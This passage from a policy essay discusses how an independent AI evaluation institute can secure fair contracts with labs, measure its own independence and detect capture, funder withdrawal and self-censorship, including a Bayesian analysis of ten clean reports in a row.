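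| Lawsuits | A promise not to sue over agreed tests and reports | No protection for tests outside the agreed limits | A ban on criticising the lab |
| Ending | Six months' notice and a public reason | Immediate suspension after a serious security breach | Cancellation at will, or because of what the other arm publishes |

The clause on length matters because evaluators can't predict how long an investigation will take. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so that the evaluators could clear up questions and fix weaknesses in earlier drafts. A lab that wanted a weaker report could have kept to the original schedule.

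No lab is likely to agree to everything in the table. The institute can compromise on the length of a visit or the number of staff it may interview if it keeps the right to tell readers about the compromise. It should give up that right last, because without it readers can't tell a thorough investigation from a restricted one. If a lab won't allow this disclosure, the evaluation arm should turn down the contract and buy ordinary access.

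### What published schemes would say about it

Brundage and colleagues' proposed AI Assurance Levels grade how much an audit can establish, not how independent the auditor is. State certification may eventually help with judging independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a California law, passed in September 2026, under which a state agency can recognise evaluators that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require developers to use these evaluators.

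A scheme called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) fits this institute better. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* introduces it and applies it to 12 African projects and three joint tests by government institutes. PAAI distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the money, computing and models a test needs. It uses descriptions instead of scores because numbers would suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

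The institute's research arm has both kinds of authority, since it chooses its questions, rents its own computers and keeps copies of the models it studies. PAAI would probably rate its independence as high. Only two of the African projects were rated that high. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for its computing with a foundation grant. The other, a South African project, used its own hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. So an evaluator doesn't need a frontier lab's budget to be independent, though both projects were limited in how much they could do.

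The evaluation arm decides how to test but depends on the labs for the models, so PAAI would call its independence partial. None of the 12 projects got a higher rating through design authority alone, though this is partly true by definition because PAAI counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The founder still has good reason not to describe the whole institute as independent when one arm is much less so.

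But PAAI would miss the institute's biggest weakness. It treats philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control because funders can't withdraw them at will during the grant period, so two foundations with shares in the same lab would count in the institute's favour. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, has a similar gap. As Bak-Coleman pointed out, it doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes. The institute could answer every specific question on the AEF-1 checklist truthfully and still have the equivalent of only 1.5 funders. A founder should therefore use the funder calculation alongside either scheme.

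### Six things to count every year

An institute can have a good charter and still behave badly, so someone the director doesn't control should measure what it does and publish the results. The warning levels below are assumptions, and the board should revise them once it has a few years of data.

| Check | Warning level | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory studies registered before they begin | Below 100 percent | Staff relabel a disappointing study as exploratory |
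| Registered studies published by their due date | Below 90 percent | Staff register only studies that will upset nobody |
| Time from final draft to publication | Unwelcome findings take twice as long as welcome ones | Security flaws need time to fix |
| Redactions, and how many affected a conclusion | An increase in two successive reports on the same lab | Staff leave out whatever they expect the lab to remove |
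| Range of methods funded | Fewer than the equivalent of three equal methods | Two methods share a blind spot |
| Agreement with evaluators who have no ties to labs | The institute's verdict is milder in most disagreements | The outsiders had less access |

The institute can measure its range of methods with the same sum it uses for its funders. If four methods get 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the research money, the squared shares add up to 0.30. Dividing 1 by 0.30 gives about 3.3, so the spread is equivalent to about 3.3 equally funded methods. If a director moved all the money into the most fashionable method, the equivalent number would fall to 1.

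As a last check, the institute could pay outsiders to repeat a fifth of its studies. These outsiders should have no lab funding, shares or job offers, and they should record their verdict before seeing the institute's. Some disagreement is healthy, but if the institute's verdict is nearly always milder, and both teams had the same model and access, the board should find out why.

### Ten clean reports in a row

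Suppose that comparable outside studies find serious problems 30 percent of the time, and the evaluation arm has just published ten reports without finding one. If each report had the same 30 percent chance of finding a problem, and the results didn't affect each other, the probability of ten clean reports would be

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or about 3 percent. That is unusual enough for the board to investigate.

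It doesn't mean that there is a 97 percent chance that something is wrong. The answer also depends on how likely the board thought this was beforehand. Suppose it had put the chance that the evaluators had gone soft at one in ten, and that soft evaluators would report a serious problem only 5 percent of the time. They would then produce ten clean reports with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they have gone soft is now

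(0.1 × 0.60) ÷ (0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.028) ≈ 0.70

or 70 percent. That leaves a 30 percent chance that the evaluators have done nothing wrong, so it would be unfair to dismiss anyone on this evidence.

The reports could also be clean because of which cases the labs chose to have reviewed. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. If honest evaluators would find serious problems in only 10 percent of the cases labs invite them to examine, they would produce ten clean reports about 35 percent of the time. The same calculation would put the chance that the evaluators had become too lenient at only 16 percent. The ten reports might also cover versions of one unusually safe model, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

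Even without such selection, some honest evaluator will eventually have a run like this. If 30 honest organisations each published ten reports, the chance that at least one found no serious problems would be about 58 percent. A journalist who covered only that organisation could write a very misleading story.

The alarm can also fail to go off. Evaluators who began to miss half of all serious problems would still find one in 15 percent of their reports, so they would have only a 20 percent chance of producing ten clean reports in a row. The board should therefore have outsiders repeat some tests every year, whether or not the alarm has gone off. After a clean run, it should choose several of the ten reports at random and have outsiders repeat those tests first.

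### How the institute could fail

A lab can reduce an evaluator's access without cancelling the contract. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI may be an example. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. OpenAI has said it is providing models, training records, monitoring information and staff support. The two sides may have understood the agreement differently, but an evaluator in this position still needs to tell readers early which questions it may be unable to answer.

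The institute should record every request for access, when the lab answered and what it provided. Slower answers, more refusals and a narrower scope than the lab announced are early signs of trouble. Delay can do as much damage as refusal. A four-month visit has about 85 working days, so a team that has to make five requests in sequence and wait ten working days for each may lose more than half its time.

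Access can also continue but stop being useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. The institute can check for this by publishing its recommendations and counting how many the lab has adopted a year later. If the lab keeps praising the evaluators but adopts none of their recommendations, their work may be helping its reputation more than it helps safety.

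There are usually more warning signs before a funder withdraws. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for outside assessment as unpredictable and insufficient, so the board shouldn't treat a friendly relationship as a guarantee. A foundation that is losing interest might offer one year's money instead of three, pay late or ask to see a draft. The board should track how many months of spending funders have already paid for or promised in a binding contract. If that falls below 24 months, the board should start looking for new funders while it can still refuse bad terms. If a funder's wealth depends on a lab, the board should also watch the lab's share price.

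Self-censorship is the hardest failure to detect, because nobody has to threaten anyone. A researcher chooses an easier question, a manager removes a sentence to avoid an argument with a lab, and new recruits learn what their colleagues consider sensible. All of this could happen while the institute met every condition in its contracts. One early sign would be a fall in proposals on subjects that embarrass the labs, particularly if staff still raised those subjects in private. The institute could also ask staff, in an anonymous yearly survey, whether they had dropped a question or softened a finding to protect access or a future job.

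The institute should also keep dated first drafts. Each year, an outside reader could compare ten of them with the published reports, without knowing which version came first, and mark which was harsher. Milder final versions wouldn't prove self-censorship, because first drafts often claim too much and reviewers are right to correct them. The research arm's reports provide a comparison, since they go through similar reviews with no access at stake. If editing made nearly all of the evaluation arm's reports milder but strengthened the research arm's findings about as often as it weakened them, the director would have to explain the difference.
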